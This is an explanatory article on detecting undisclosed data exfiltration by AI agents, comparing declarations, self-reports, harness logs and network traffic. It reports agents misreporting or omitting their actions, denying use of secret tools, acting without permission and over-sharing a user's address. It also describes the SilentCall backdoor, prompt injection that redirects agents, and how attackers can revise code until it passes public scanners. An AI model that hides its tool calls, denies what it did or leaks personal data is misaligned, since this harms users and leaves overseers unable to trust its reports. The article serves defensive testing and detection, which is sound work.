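# Detecting data exfiltration by AI agents that do not report their tool use

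## Agents, tools and the four records of a tool call

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search for flights, send email or run commands on a computer. The software around the model, called the harness, offers the model its tools, executes its calls and returns the results. An agent needs personal data to book travel or answer mail, so any tool call it makes could send that data to someone who should not have it.

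Exfiltration is the transfer of data to a recipient that the user or operator has not authorised. People testing for it often work with a black-box agent, one whose weights, prompts, code and internal logs they cannot inspect. The agent comes with a list of its tools and gives an account of what it did, but either the list or the account can be wrong.

### How a tool call happens

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model itself executes nothing. The harness sends the model the user's request and definitions of the available tools. If a tool would help, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The harness extracts the arguments and runs the tool's code, which may run entirely on the local machine or contact one or more outside servers. The harness then adds the result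 to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its final reply.

The model receives a tool's definition before the call and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code, so neither the model nor the user can see what the code does in between. A company that builds on Claude runs most tools on its own machines, but Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its servers, where a single request may trigger several searches before a response comes back.

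Many agents get some of their tools from third parties, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This open standard, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets agents discover and call tools that separate servers offer. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, distinguishes three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a desktop assistant. Each client inside the host manages a connection to one server, and the servers are programs that provide the tools. In the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, its description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and gets a result back.

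The protocol governs only these messages. A server that receives a call to a weather tool can query a weather service, write a file or notify an advertising firm, and the messages between client and server look the same in each case.

### Four records of one event

A travel agent built in this way might declare two tools, `search_flights` and `book_flight`. A traveller gives it her email address and passport number and asks for a seat on a morning flight. The agent replies "Booked", but the response field that should list the tools used contains an empty list. Meanwhile, a request carrying her email address and passport number goes to a host that belongs to neither the agent's supplier nor the airline. Up to four records of this event may exist, written by different parties.

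The declaration, or declared tool list, gives the name, description and input format of each tool that an agent or its supplier says the agent has. The supplier writes it or, under MCP, each server's author does. Some suppliers also publish an agent card, a summary of the agent's abilities for other software to read. Whoever writes a declaration can leave things out, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that MCP has no built-in mechanism for comparing a description with the code behind it. The list can also change over time and may differ with the caller's authorisation, so a tester and a paying customer may see different lists. In the travel example, the declaration contains `search_flights` and `book_flight` but nothing about a third host.

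The self-report is the agent's account of what it did, in its reply or in a trace that it supplies. The model writes the reply, while the supplier's software typically assembles the trace. Either can mislead without any intent to deceive. A model that has never seen the code of `book_flight`, for instance, can only report that it booked a flight. In the example, the self-report consists of the word "Booked" and the empty list. The empty list is suspicious because something must have made the booking, but it proves only that the trace is incomplete. The supplier may never have filled in the field.

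The harness log is the harness's own record of calls and results. Whoever operates the harness controls the log and can edit it, cut it short or never switch it on. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends that clients log tool use for audit but does not require it. Even a complete log covers only what passes through the harness: the call as the model emitted it and the result as the tool returned it. For the travel agent, the log would contain a call to `book_flight`, with the traveller's details as arguments, and a confirmation. It might also contain a call that names the third host, depending on how the leak happened, but the tester cannot check because the supplier holds the log.

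A company may also keep logs that it has not read. OpenAI's research agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites, and the company did not know at the time, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. OpenAI's count of unwanted agent behaviour, roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September 2026, kept rising as its teams worked through internal logs.

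Network traffic differs in that the tester, or whoever runs the network, can make the record. Neither the model nor a tool's developer can alter someone else's capture, but they can keep things out of it by encrypting or disguising the content, or by sending it from an unmonitored machine. The last of these happens in ordinary use. Two consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, run on dedicated cloud computers, as the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) explains. A user who records her own laptop's traffic would see her conversation with such an agent but none of the requests it makes elsewhere. In the travel example, if the tester controls the machine on which the tools run, the capture contains connections to the airline and the third host. Once the tester can read the encrypted traffic, it also shows the email address and passport number sent to the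 third host.

A metadata check uses only the declaration and the self-report. The travel agent could pass such a check for undeclared tools, because its self-report lists no undeclared tools. Wire-level monitoring inspects the traffic that the agent and its tools produce, independently of what they report. Its success depends heavily on the observation point, which is the place where the monitor records activity.

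### Five ways an undeclared transfer arises

An undeclared tool is any function or outside service that the agent uses but that is missing from the declared tool list. Hidden behaviour inside a declared tool also counts. The travel agent's request to the third host could have any of five causes, which differ in which records they leave clean. A record is clean if everything in it would also have been left by a harmless run.

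The supplier may have built an outside service into the product, such as one for analytics or error reporting, and left it off the list. Such a service can run outside the tool-calling loop, in which case the harness log has no entry for it. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded the traffic of the ten most popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions. Two of them, Sider and Merlin, sent chat and user identifiers to Google Analytics, and Merlin also sent the user's raw query. Merlin also collected what users typed into web forms, including a social security number on a US tax site. Such a transfer is undeclared only if the supplier has not disclosed the recipient, and the traffic alone does not show whether it has. If the supplier sends the data through its own servers first, a capture on the user's side does not show the onward transfer either.

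Harness logs are least able to reveal exfiltration when the code that does it is hidden in a declared tool. In September 2025, a developer released version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a package that imitated a legitimate MCP server for sending email. According to the security firm Koi Security, cited in The Hacker News (2025), it was the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. SC Media reports that fifteen earlier versions were harmless; the new one added a blind copy of every message to an outside address. The model called an email tool and the tool sent the email, so the harness log would have contained nothing unusual. Even a list of contacted hosts might have looked normal, since a blind copy can travel through the same mail service as the original message, so someone would have had to read the recipients to notice it.

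Shi and colleagues give a milder example, a weather tool whose code also stores the city that the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Their automated checker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) because the description and the code did not match. That figure overstates how many tools leak data, because the most frequent fault was a description that promised more than the code delivered. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the flagged cases (about 470 tools), and data leakage is only one of three kinds of side effect in that group. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) covers 10,655 MCP servers and finds privacy-leakage risks, which are possible leaks rather than confirmed transfers, in 1,317 of them (12.4%). That count includes data that ends up in logs or in a tool's visible output as well as data that the server sends out.

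In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted attack code into tools from 109 real MCP servers, kept the tools' interfaces, inputs and outputs looking benign, and confirmed the attacks in captured network traffic. They included only attack techniques that leave a verifiable pattern in traffic, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how much hidden code a capture would miss.

A publisher can also train the model itself to make an extra call and not report it, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did in *SilentCall*. The declaration and the reply then contain nothing suspicious, but the call has to pass through the harness, and whoever operates the harness can see it.

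An honest model can still follow an attacker's instructions. Agents read web pages, files and emails, and a model cannot reliably distinguish text it should process from instructions it should obey. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the text, a technique called prompt injection. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files into public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When a developer's assistant read such a file, the planted text redirected it to a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that the reply in such attacks can look harmless while the data leaves in a network request. The harness log does contain the call, but possibly as one plausible entry among many.

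MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, covers much of this under *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. In this technique, sensitive information is encoded in the input parameters of a tool that can write or send something, and the call looks like a legitimate action, such as sending an email, creating a document, updating a customer record or generating an image. The tool may be legitimate and triggered by an injected prompt, or it may be malicious. A poisoned tool can also change the inputs and destination of a separate, legitimate tool that the victim is using normally. A companion entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covers the logic hidden in poisoned tools.

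Both entries assume an adversary, but personal data also leaks without one. In September 2026 a Toronto man let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agent arranged a pickup and gave the buyer the man's home address without his knowledge, and that when the buyer arrived late at night, the agent told the buyer the seller was there. *AgentRaft* (2026) gives a smaller example of over-sharing, in which a user asks an agent to email the total cost of an order to a tax address and the agent attaches the full invoice. *SPILLage* (2026), which studies web agents, describes the user's expectation that the agent will share only the information needed to complete the task. A list of tools doesn't express that expectation, so an agent can violate it without contradicting its declaration.

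It is hard to predict what an agent will report in these cases. A Korean journalist describes one example in OhmyNews' *"당신 이메일, 외부에 넘겼다" AI 정보 유출의 피해자가 됐다* (roughly, "'I passed your email on': I became the victim of an AI leak"). He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find research papers. It told him afterwards that it had given his email address to an outside search service, unprompted and only once. He did not believe it and checked the access records for those hours, which showed about 40 transfers. Some went to databases that do not require an address and only respond a little faster if they get one. This is one man's account, but he had records to check the agent's report against, which most users do not have.

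| Cause | Declaration | Self-report | Harness log | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's undisclosed service | Clean | Clean | Often clean | Shows the transfer, unless it starts from the supplier's own servers |
| Hidden code in a declared tool | Clean | Clean | Clean | Shows the transfer, sometimes to an expected host |
| Model trained to make a hidden call | Clean | Clean | Shows the call | Shows the transfer |
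| Planted instructions | Clean | Can be clean | Shows the call | Shows the transfer |
| Careless over-sharing | Clean | Varies | Shows the data in the arguments | Shows the transfer, often to an expected host |

The last column assumes that the monitor sits where the traffic passes and that the tester can read the content.

### What the tester has to decide

A tester working from outside the agent has to establish whether personal data left, who it was sent to, and whether that was allowed. The cause affects the remedy but can be determined later, because sending a passport number to someone who should not have it is a problem whether it resulted from a rogue developer or a model error.

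For the travel agent, the tester can answer the first two questions from the capture, at least as far as a host's name identifies its owner. It is harder to tell whether the transfer was permitted. An airline needs a passport number for many international flights, so the number's presence in outgoing traffic is little evidence of exfiltration. The third host might belong to a data broker, or to a company that checks travel documents for the airline and that the traveller accepted in the booking terms. Traffic to an expected host can also carry exfiltrated data, as the blind copies of postmark-mcp show. The tester therefore needs a statement of which recipients may have which data, and the declared tool list, with its two function names, does not include one.

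## What an agent's own report leaves out

An agent's report can leave out a transfer for three reasons. The supplier's format may have no place for it. The agent may have shortened its account and dropped the transfer along with most of its other work. Or the agent may have concealed the transfer. Concealment here means that the agent omits or denies a call it could see, and brevity does not explain why. It does not require an intention to deceive.

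A traveller who reads "Booked" cannot tell these three cases apart. The information a tester gets from an agent's silence depends on how often a leaking agent stays silent compared with a harmless one, which differs among the three cases.

### Replies with no place for a tool call

Many agents answer in a fixed format. If the format includes a list of tools used, the list may be empty, like the travel agent's, only because the supplier's software never fills it in. A tester can check for this by setting a task that the agent cannot complete without a declared tool, such as looking up a price that changes every hour. If the answer is right and the list is still empty, the software is not recording that tool's use, and an empty list is not evidence that the agent used no tools. If the list names the tool, the software records calls to that tool but may still leave out calls to undeclared ones.

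An agent that writes freely could mention a transfer in its reasoning between tool calls but omit it from its final reply, and that reasoning often does not reach the tester. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for such reasoning in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions contained any, and its median length was 40 characters.

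No reporting format can reveal a transfer that happens inside a tool's code, because the transfer never appears in the model's context. The discussion below covers only calls that the model made itself and could have reported.

### Shortened reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of an agent's work its final message covers. They used the 5,115 sessions that had both a final message and a log of tool calls. A language model split each message into separate claims, such as "I updated the config file", and the researchers then tried to match each claim to an action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. Where the rules failed, a language model read the claim beside the candidate actions and decided. The rules settled 45.2% of claims and the model 52.8%. For each session, the researchers then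 computed

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to ÷ all logged actions).

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Two features of the method distort the 9.4% figure, in opposite directions. The matching model accepted too many claims as supported, which makes reports look more complete than they are. When the researchers checked 99 of its decisions by hand, they found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had found it for 67%. But each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all the handlers" counts as one edit even if the log contains twelve. Under this rule, a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of a 59-action log, even if every claim is true. The figure therefore shows that reports name few individual actions, not that they hide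 nine-tenths of the work.

A separate test avoids the matching problem. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list against the real log with F1, which combines the share of the list that was correct with the share of the logged action types that the list included. A perfect score is 1. The mean score was 0.20, so someone with only the report would learn little about what the agent had done.

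These omissions do not make a short report deceptive. A report that mentioned every file the agent opened would be as long as the log, and a developer who wants to know whether the bug is fixed would not read it. The omission rate was also only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a tester cannot treat a thin report as a warning sign or a slightly fuller one as reassurance.

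When agents departed from their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log, and this tendency grew with the size of the departure (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reports may therefore be especially likely to omit transfers that nobody asked for, since these are usually departures from the plan. This is a conjecture, because the comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and network access, and did not examine unrequested transfers separately.

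A report can also contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat with the record of the work before each one. It counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

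Most such claims seem to concern what the work achieved. The researchers classified a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. The true share may be higher, because users can challenge only what they notice, and a failed fix is easier to notice than an extra network request. Even so, the 37% figure is not an estimate of how often agents lie about transfers.

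Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the record of the session. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. It would be of little use to someone testing a black-box agent, who doesn't have the record. It also checks only the claims a report makes, so it would miss a transfer that the report leaves out.

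Both studies draw on the same collection of sessions, 82.9% of which come from one product, Claude Code. The studies are therefore not independent evidence about agents in general. An agent that books flights, for example, may report more or less than one that edits code.

### Concealed calls

Pallakonda and colleagues built SilentCall, a hidden-call attack that allows a direct comparison between concealment and ordinary reporting. They modified two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models handled ordinary requests correctly until the date in their instructions reached 2026, then began adding a command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage. When they added it, they also made the call the user needed 95–97% of the time.

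The researchers tested six modified versions on 1,000 requests with the 2026 date and the same requests with earlier dates. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word or word fragment. Every version made the hidden call in at least 99.6% of cases with the 2026 date and at most 0.6% with earlier dates. No reply mentioned the upload. When the researchers made the models' word choice more random, fewer than 0.4% of replies did.

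The researchers then put the same call and its result in the unmodified model's context, and that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The modified models' silence therefore comes from their training. To find mentions, the researchers searched the replies for a distinctive piece of text from the upload command. They may have missed vague admissions, but these are unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and over 90%.

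The unmodified model was more open about its actions than the coding agents, which mentioned one in eleven, but the sessions were very different. The SilentCall conversations had two or three user messages and few calls, one of which sent credentials to a stranger, while the median coding session had 59 actions, most of them routine. An unmodified agent may well mention a strange upload in a short task but leave it out of the summary of a long one. Testers are therefore likely to get the most informative reports by keeping each task short.

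The experiment also shows how a test can miss a leak. Anyone who tested these models with a 2025 date would almost never have seen the hidden call, in the reply or anywhere else. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other conditions, such as a region, an account or a topic, could act as the trigger instead of the date. A tester can vary the obvious conditions but cannot try them all. The study covers two sizes of one model family, with one trigger. It shows that such models are possible but does not measure how common they are.

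The agent's replies were useless for detection, but its tool calls revealed the attack. The researchers built a two-stage monitor that inspects each call before it runs. First, a small classifier reads the call alone and labels it safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 shell commands, the recommended version caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second per call. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With a smaller language model in the second stage, the monitor let through two malicious calls that the classifier had labeled critical.

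Every malicious call used the same upload command, so the 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises this command regardless of the surrounding conversation. It does not show how many other commands the monitor would catch, although the classifier had not seen this one in training. The false-positive rate is based on more varied data, since the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. How many false alarms such a rate would produce in practice depends on how rare leaks are, which a later section covers.

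The monitor has to run in the harness, so it suits a company running a downloaded model on its own machines but not a tester with a black-box agent. It would also miss a leak hidden in a tool's code. The same study describes two other methods that work, but both require the model's weights. One samples the model's output at very high randomness until the hidden call appears, and the other compares the weights with those of a clean version.

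### Asking the agent

If an agent does not volunteer information, a tester can ask for it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models admit to something they have just done. The models played a bluffing card game and were offered a secret tool, either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints. The researchers took 114 cases in which a model had accepted the tool and continued each in four ways. They told the model either that an observer could check the record of its decision or that the observer would see only its public report. In half of the continuations, the model also faced a ten-point penalty if the observer established that it had accepted. The researchers then asked the model directly whether it had accepted the tool.

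The model denied it in 72 of the 456 continuations and also kept the tool in 65 of those. The published rates imply that 70 of the denials came from the 228 continuations in which the observer saw only the report, and two from the 228 in which the observer could check. The penalty had no consistent effect.

Denial rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool every time the observer had only its report, for a total of 48 denials. Claude Opus 5 never denied it, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. The researchers also offered fair tools as a control. Both OpenAI models told the truth about these, but Sonnet 5 often denied accepting them too, so hiding an unfair advantage can't fully explain its denials.

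These results come from a game that involves bluffing, and a model may have treated its public report as another move. A travel agent has no opponents to mislead. But nearly all the denials occurred when the model's answer was the only evidence available, as it is for a tester who sees nothing else. Telling the agent that someone will compare its answer with a record may help, though nobody has shown that this works outside the game.

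Letting the agent file a report at any time does not solve the problem either. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The misbehaviour was following a planted hint, using a supposedly leaked answer, or letting a user's demographic details sway a recommendation. A separate model judged which cases deserved a report. When reporting was optional, the four models reported about 16% as often as they should have according to those judgments.

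Requiring at least one call to the reporting tools raised the figure to 87%, and rewarding a call raised it to 147%, which means that the models filed more reports than there were cases to report. The extra reports were all of low severity, and Golchin and Wetter state that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. They also describe a case that the judge rated as highly severe and one model reported as minor. The lack of high-severity reports thus seems to reflect, at least in part, how the models rated their own conduct. None of the cases involved a data leak, so the percentages do not carry over to exfiltration.

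Forgetting can explain only a small part of the false reports that agents gave in one set of simulated tasks. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied tasks where an agent had acted without permission and then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. Showing the agent a true log of its activity before it reported reduced the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. Forgetting might matter more in long sessions, where details do get lost, but this experiment doesn't settle that. A tester who has a complete log to show the agent could also read it directly.

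### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a tester should conclude from a report that mentions no transfer. The tester starts with a prior, the probability of a leak before reading the report. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | leak) ÷ P(silence | no leak).

Multiplying the prior odds of a leak by this ratio gives the odds after reading the report. If leaking and harmless agents are equally likely to stay silent, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds. This is true of a reporting field that never works, a leak inside a tool's code, and SilentCall.

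For shortened reports, suppose that a leaking agent omits the relevant call 90.6% of the time, the average omission in the coding sessions, and that a harmless agent never mentions a transfer, because it has none to mention. The ratio is then 0.906. With a prior of 1%, the probability of a leak after a silent report is

(0.01 × 0.906) ÷ (0.01 × 0.906 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0091,

or about 0.91%. The report has removed less than a tenth of the tester's suspicion. The same calculation with figures from the other experiments gives a wide range.

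| Behaviour of a leaking agent | Chance that it stays silent or denies the leak | Probability of a leak afterwards, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the call, as in SilentCall | 100% | 1% |
| Omits it as often as coding agents omit an average action | 90.6% | 0.91% |
| Denies it as often as the four models that Zeng and Rudzicz questioned, when only the report was visible | 31% | 0.31% |
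| Mentions it as often as the unmodified model in SilentCall | Under 10% | About 0.1% or less |

If a tester knew that the last row applied, the agent's silence would be good evidence that no leak had occurred. With a black-box agent, nobody outside the supplier knows which row applies, and leaks may have a mix of causes. Suppose that half of all leaks happen inside tool code, where the agent can't report them, and that agents mention 90% of the rest. Silence then lowers the probability of a leak from 1% to about 0.55%, and roughly nine-tenths of the unreported leaks are inside tool code. Honest reports mostly reveal the leaks that are easiest to find by other means.

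The 0.91% depends on several assumptions. The 1% prior matters least, because the likelihood ratio is the same for any prior. It is more doubtful that an agent is as likely to leave out a leaking call as an average action. The 90.6% is an average that includes routine steps such as opening files. An agent might mention a transfer to an outside host more often because it is unusual, or less often because it was not part of the plan.

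The calculation also assumes that a leak takes a single call. If it took ten calls and the agent decided independently whether to mention each one, the agent would omit all ten only 37% of the time, and a report that mentioned none of them would lower the probability of a leak to about 0.37%. But the decisions are unlikely to be independent, since whatever led the agent to omit the first call probably applies to the others.

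The assumption that harmless agents never mention a transfer matters most when an agent does report one. If the assumption were exactly true, any admission would prove a leak. Suppose instead that 1% of harmless agents wrongly report a transfer, while leaking agents mention theirs 9.4% of the time. An admission then raises the probability of a leak from 1% to about 8.7%, while silence lowers it much less. Pressing agents to report would weaken this evidence, since the models that Golchin and Wetter rewarded for reporting filed more reports than the cases warranted. An admission is also a poor guide to the size of a leak, as the Korean journalist's access records showed.

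## Why checking declared tools misses a leak

A tester could learn more from an agent's report by comparing it with an independent record. The declared tool list is the easiest record to get, but it is rarely independent because the supplier usually controls both the list and the software that produces the report.

### The check as an algorithm

Let D be the declared tool list, and let R be the list of tools that the agent reports using. A basic metadata check has three steps:

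1. For each tool in R, look for its name in D. If the name is missing, flag an undeclared tool.
2. For each tool in D, scan the description for suspicious text, such as an order to ignore other tools or to keep something from the user. If the scan finds any, flag the tool.
3. If neither step has flagged anything, pass the agent.

For the travel agent, D contains `search_flights` and `book_flight`, and R is empty. Step 1 has nothing to look up, and step 2 finds two ordinary descriptions. The agent passes even though it sent a passport number to a third host.

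Step 1 flags an agent only if R contains a tool that is not in D (R \ D ≠ ∅). An agent that reports nothing therefore always passes, and each tool it adds to its report can only make a flag more likely. A complete report might not help either. If the request to the third host came from the code of `book_flight`, an honest R would contain only `book_flight`, which is in D.

### Two agents with the same records

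A second travel agent could work exactly like the first except that it never contacts the third host. It would declare the same two tools, reply "Booked" and return the same empty list. A metadata check takes only D and R as input, so it must give both agents the same result. This remains true if the tester uses a better language model for the text scan, adds rules about which tools should appear together, or repeats the test a hundred times, as long as the two agents produce the same D and R each time. The leaking agent might take slightly longer to reply because it makes an extra request, but a check that measured this would be observing the agent's behaviour and would no longer be a metadata check.

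In practice, some leaking agents do leave unusual records. How far a metadata check can get then depends on how much the records of the two groups differ:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P_leak, P_harmless).

Here P_leak is the probability distribution of D and R among leaking agents, and P_harmless is the distribution among harmless ones. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of records under the two distributions. The inequality follows because the records that a check flags are one such set. A check does no better than flagging agents at random when the distance is 0, and a perfect check is possible when it is 1.

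Suppose 20% of leaking agents leave records that no harmless agent would leave, while the other 80% have records distributed exactly like those of harmless agents. The distance between the two groups' record distributions is then 0.2, and a good check can catch the 20% without false alarms. To catch 60% of all leaking agents, it would also have to flag half of the remaining 80%, and therefore half of all harmless agents.

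### Failing agents that report nothing

A tester can close the loophole in step 1 by failing any agent whose R is empty when the task could not have succeeded without a tool. The travel agent would fail under this rule, and suppliers would have a reason to make their reporting work.

But the harmless travel agent also fails, because its list is empty too. If each agent's supplier then repairs the reporting software, both agents report `book_flight` and pass, so the rule still doesn't distinguish the harmless agent from the one that leaks data.

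Even if leaking agents left the list empty twice as often as harmless ones, an empty list would raise the probability of a leak only from 1% to about 2%. A tester who applies the rule should therefore record "could not verify", not "leaks data". A company may reasonably refuse to buy an agent it cannot verify, but that is a decision about acceptable risk. A supplier could also meet the company's requirement with a list that is accurate but omits the third host.

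### What a declaration proves

The same problem arises when one agent relies on another agent's description of itself. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol, lets an agent delegate a task to an agent that another organisation runs. The first agent reads the skills listed on the second one's agent card and decides whether to send the task, typically without human review. A2A by design does not show the first agent which tools the second one then calls.

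Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification for attacks that break none of its rules. With the help of a language model, they turned the text into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions and searched it for weaknesses. One of the eleven weaknesses they confirmed is that agents declare the skills on their own cards and the protocol has no way to verify them. A rogue agent can advertise skills it lacks, receive confidential data along with a task, and return made-up results. The attack works even if everyone enables every optional safeguard, including signed cards. The analysis covers the specification, not agents in use, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

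A supplier signs a card by computing a signature from its text with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims. The travel agent's supplier could sign a card that lists flight search and booking but omits the third host, and the signature would be valid. The signature would also prove what the supplier had claimed, which could matter in a dispute if someone later found the transfer by other means.

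MCP has a comparable feature for single tools. A server's author can add annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or able to contact outside services. Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), clients should treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The version online in mid-July 2026 contained the same rule, along with an acknowledgement that the protocol itself cannot enforce it. A client therefore has to decide whether to trust the server's author before it can rely on an annotation.

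*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, describes how a client might use the labels to run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but request confirmation for a destructive one. This protects users against accidental deletion better than against exfiltration. A lookup tool that also copies the query to an analytics firm changes nothing on the user's machine, so its author might well mark it as read-only, and the client would then run it without asking.

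Several proposals would label tools by their risk of exfiltration. One would mark whether a tool reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out, so that the client can block any session that combines all three. If the labels are honest, this could stop a planted instruction from using harmless tools to leak data, but a tool author who wanted to hide a transfer would leave off the label.

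The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made tool declarations more consistent. According to its *Key Changes* (2026), the list of tools no longer varies between connections. If the server follows the specification, a tester and a customer with the same permissions should therefore receive the same list at the same time.

### Descriptions and code

Someone who has a tool's source code can check its description directly. Shi and colleagues, who found mismatches in 1,907 MCP tools, define a mismatch as

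F_claimed ≠ F_actual, or E_actual ⊈ E_claimed.

F is what the tool does, and E is the set of effects it has on its surroundings, such as writing a file or sending data. The first condition covers a weather tool that returns exchange rates. The second covers effects missing from the description, including exfiltration. A metadata check has access to F_claimed and E_claimed but not to F or E.

Shi and colleagues found a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. A user might have chosen it to keep a document on her own machine. Another tool was described as only echoing a message, but its code added a secret key to the reply. Neither case need involve malice, since developers change code and forget to update the description, or copy a description from a similar tool.

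Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one mismatched tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of all mismatched tools. A company that uses only a few servers may therefore have none or many. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the text scan in step 2 cannot check them.

These counts come from an automated checker, DCIChecker, and may be too low. DCIChecker collects a tool's code, including the functions it calls up to three levels down, and asks a language model both whether the code and the description are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a further query to decide. The researchers reviewed 200 flagged and 200 passed tools by hand and found eight wrongly flagged and five wrongly passed.

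In this sample, the checker found 97.46% of mismatches. That figure applies to the full collection only if flagged and passed tools are equally common there, as they were in the sample. The checker passed about 15,100 tools in the full collection. If it was wrong about 5 in every 200 of them, as in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatches and found roughly 83% of the total. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the true number of mismatches is above 1,907.

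DCIChecker needs a tool's source code, so it does not help someone who is testing a black-box agent.

### Scanners for malicious tools

Security scanners also inspect tools before anyone uses them, and most read code as well as descriptions. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners. They used a language model to write code for 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, confirmed that each piece worked, and inserted it into 5,727 real tools, which otherwise still functioned normally. They also collected 4,846 unmodified tools from 1,147 code repositories to measure false alarms.

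The table covers one behaviour, sending a tool's inputs to an outside host, which the researchers tested in 441 tools (100 for VirusTotal). The share of harmless repositories flagged is the average of the published rates for 11 categories of tool, weighted by the number of repositories in each.

| Scanner | How it works | Exfiltrating tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
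| VirusTotal | Combines many antivirus programs | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | Searches code for insecure patterns | 16.8% | 63% |
| Semgrep | Searches code for suspicious patterns | 62.6% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | Language model reads code and descriptions | 46.9% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Language model reads code and descriptions | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Language model reads code and descriptions | 66.0% | 36% |
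| All six combined | Flags a tool if any scanner does | 9.3% | 66% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that existing scanners have limited effectiveness, and the table supports this for most of them. AntGroup's scanner flagged 34% of the exfiltrating tools and 36% of the harmless repositories, so its alarm gave almost no information about whether a tool exfiltrates data. The combined scanner missed few leaks, but it also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless repositories. If 1% of tools leak, a tool it flags has about a 1.4% chance of leaking. The alarms counted as false do appear to be false, since two of the researchers read 200 tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

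Cisco's scanner did much better than this verdict suggests. It caught 86.4% of the exfiltrating tools and flagged seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories. With the same 1% prior, an alarm from this scanner raises the probability of a leak to almost 60%. Exfiltration was one of the easier behaviours to detect, and the same scanner missed at least 90% of tools that hijacked the computer's processors.

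It would probably score below 86.4% against a careful attacker. The researchers reused 100 pieces of code for each behaviour and did not write them to get past particular scanners, but an attacker can run a public scanner on a tool and revise the code until it passes.

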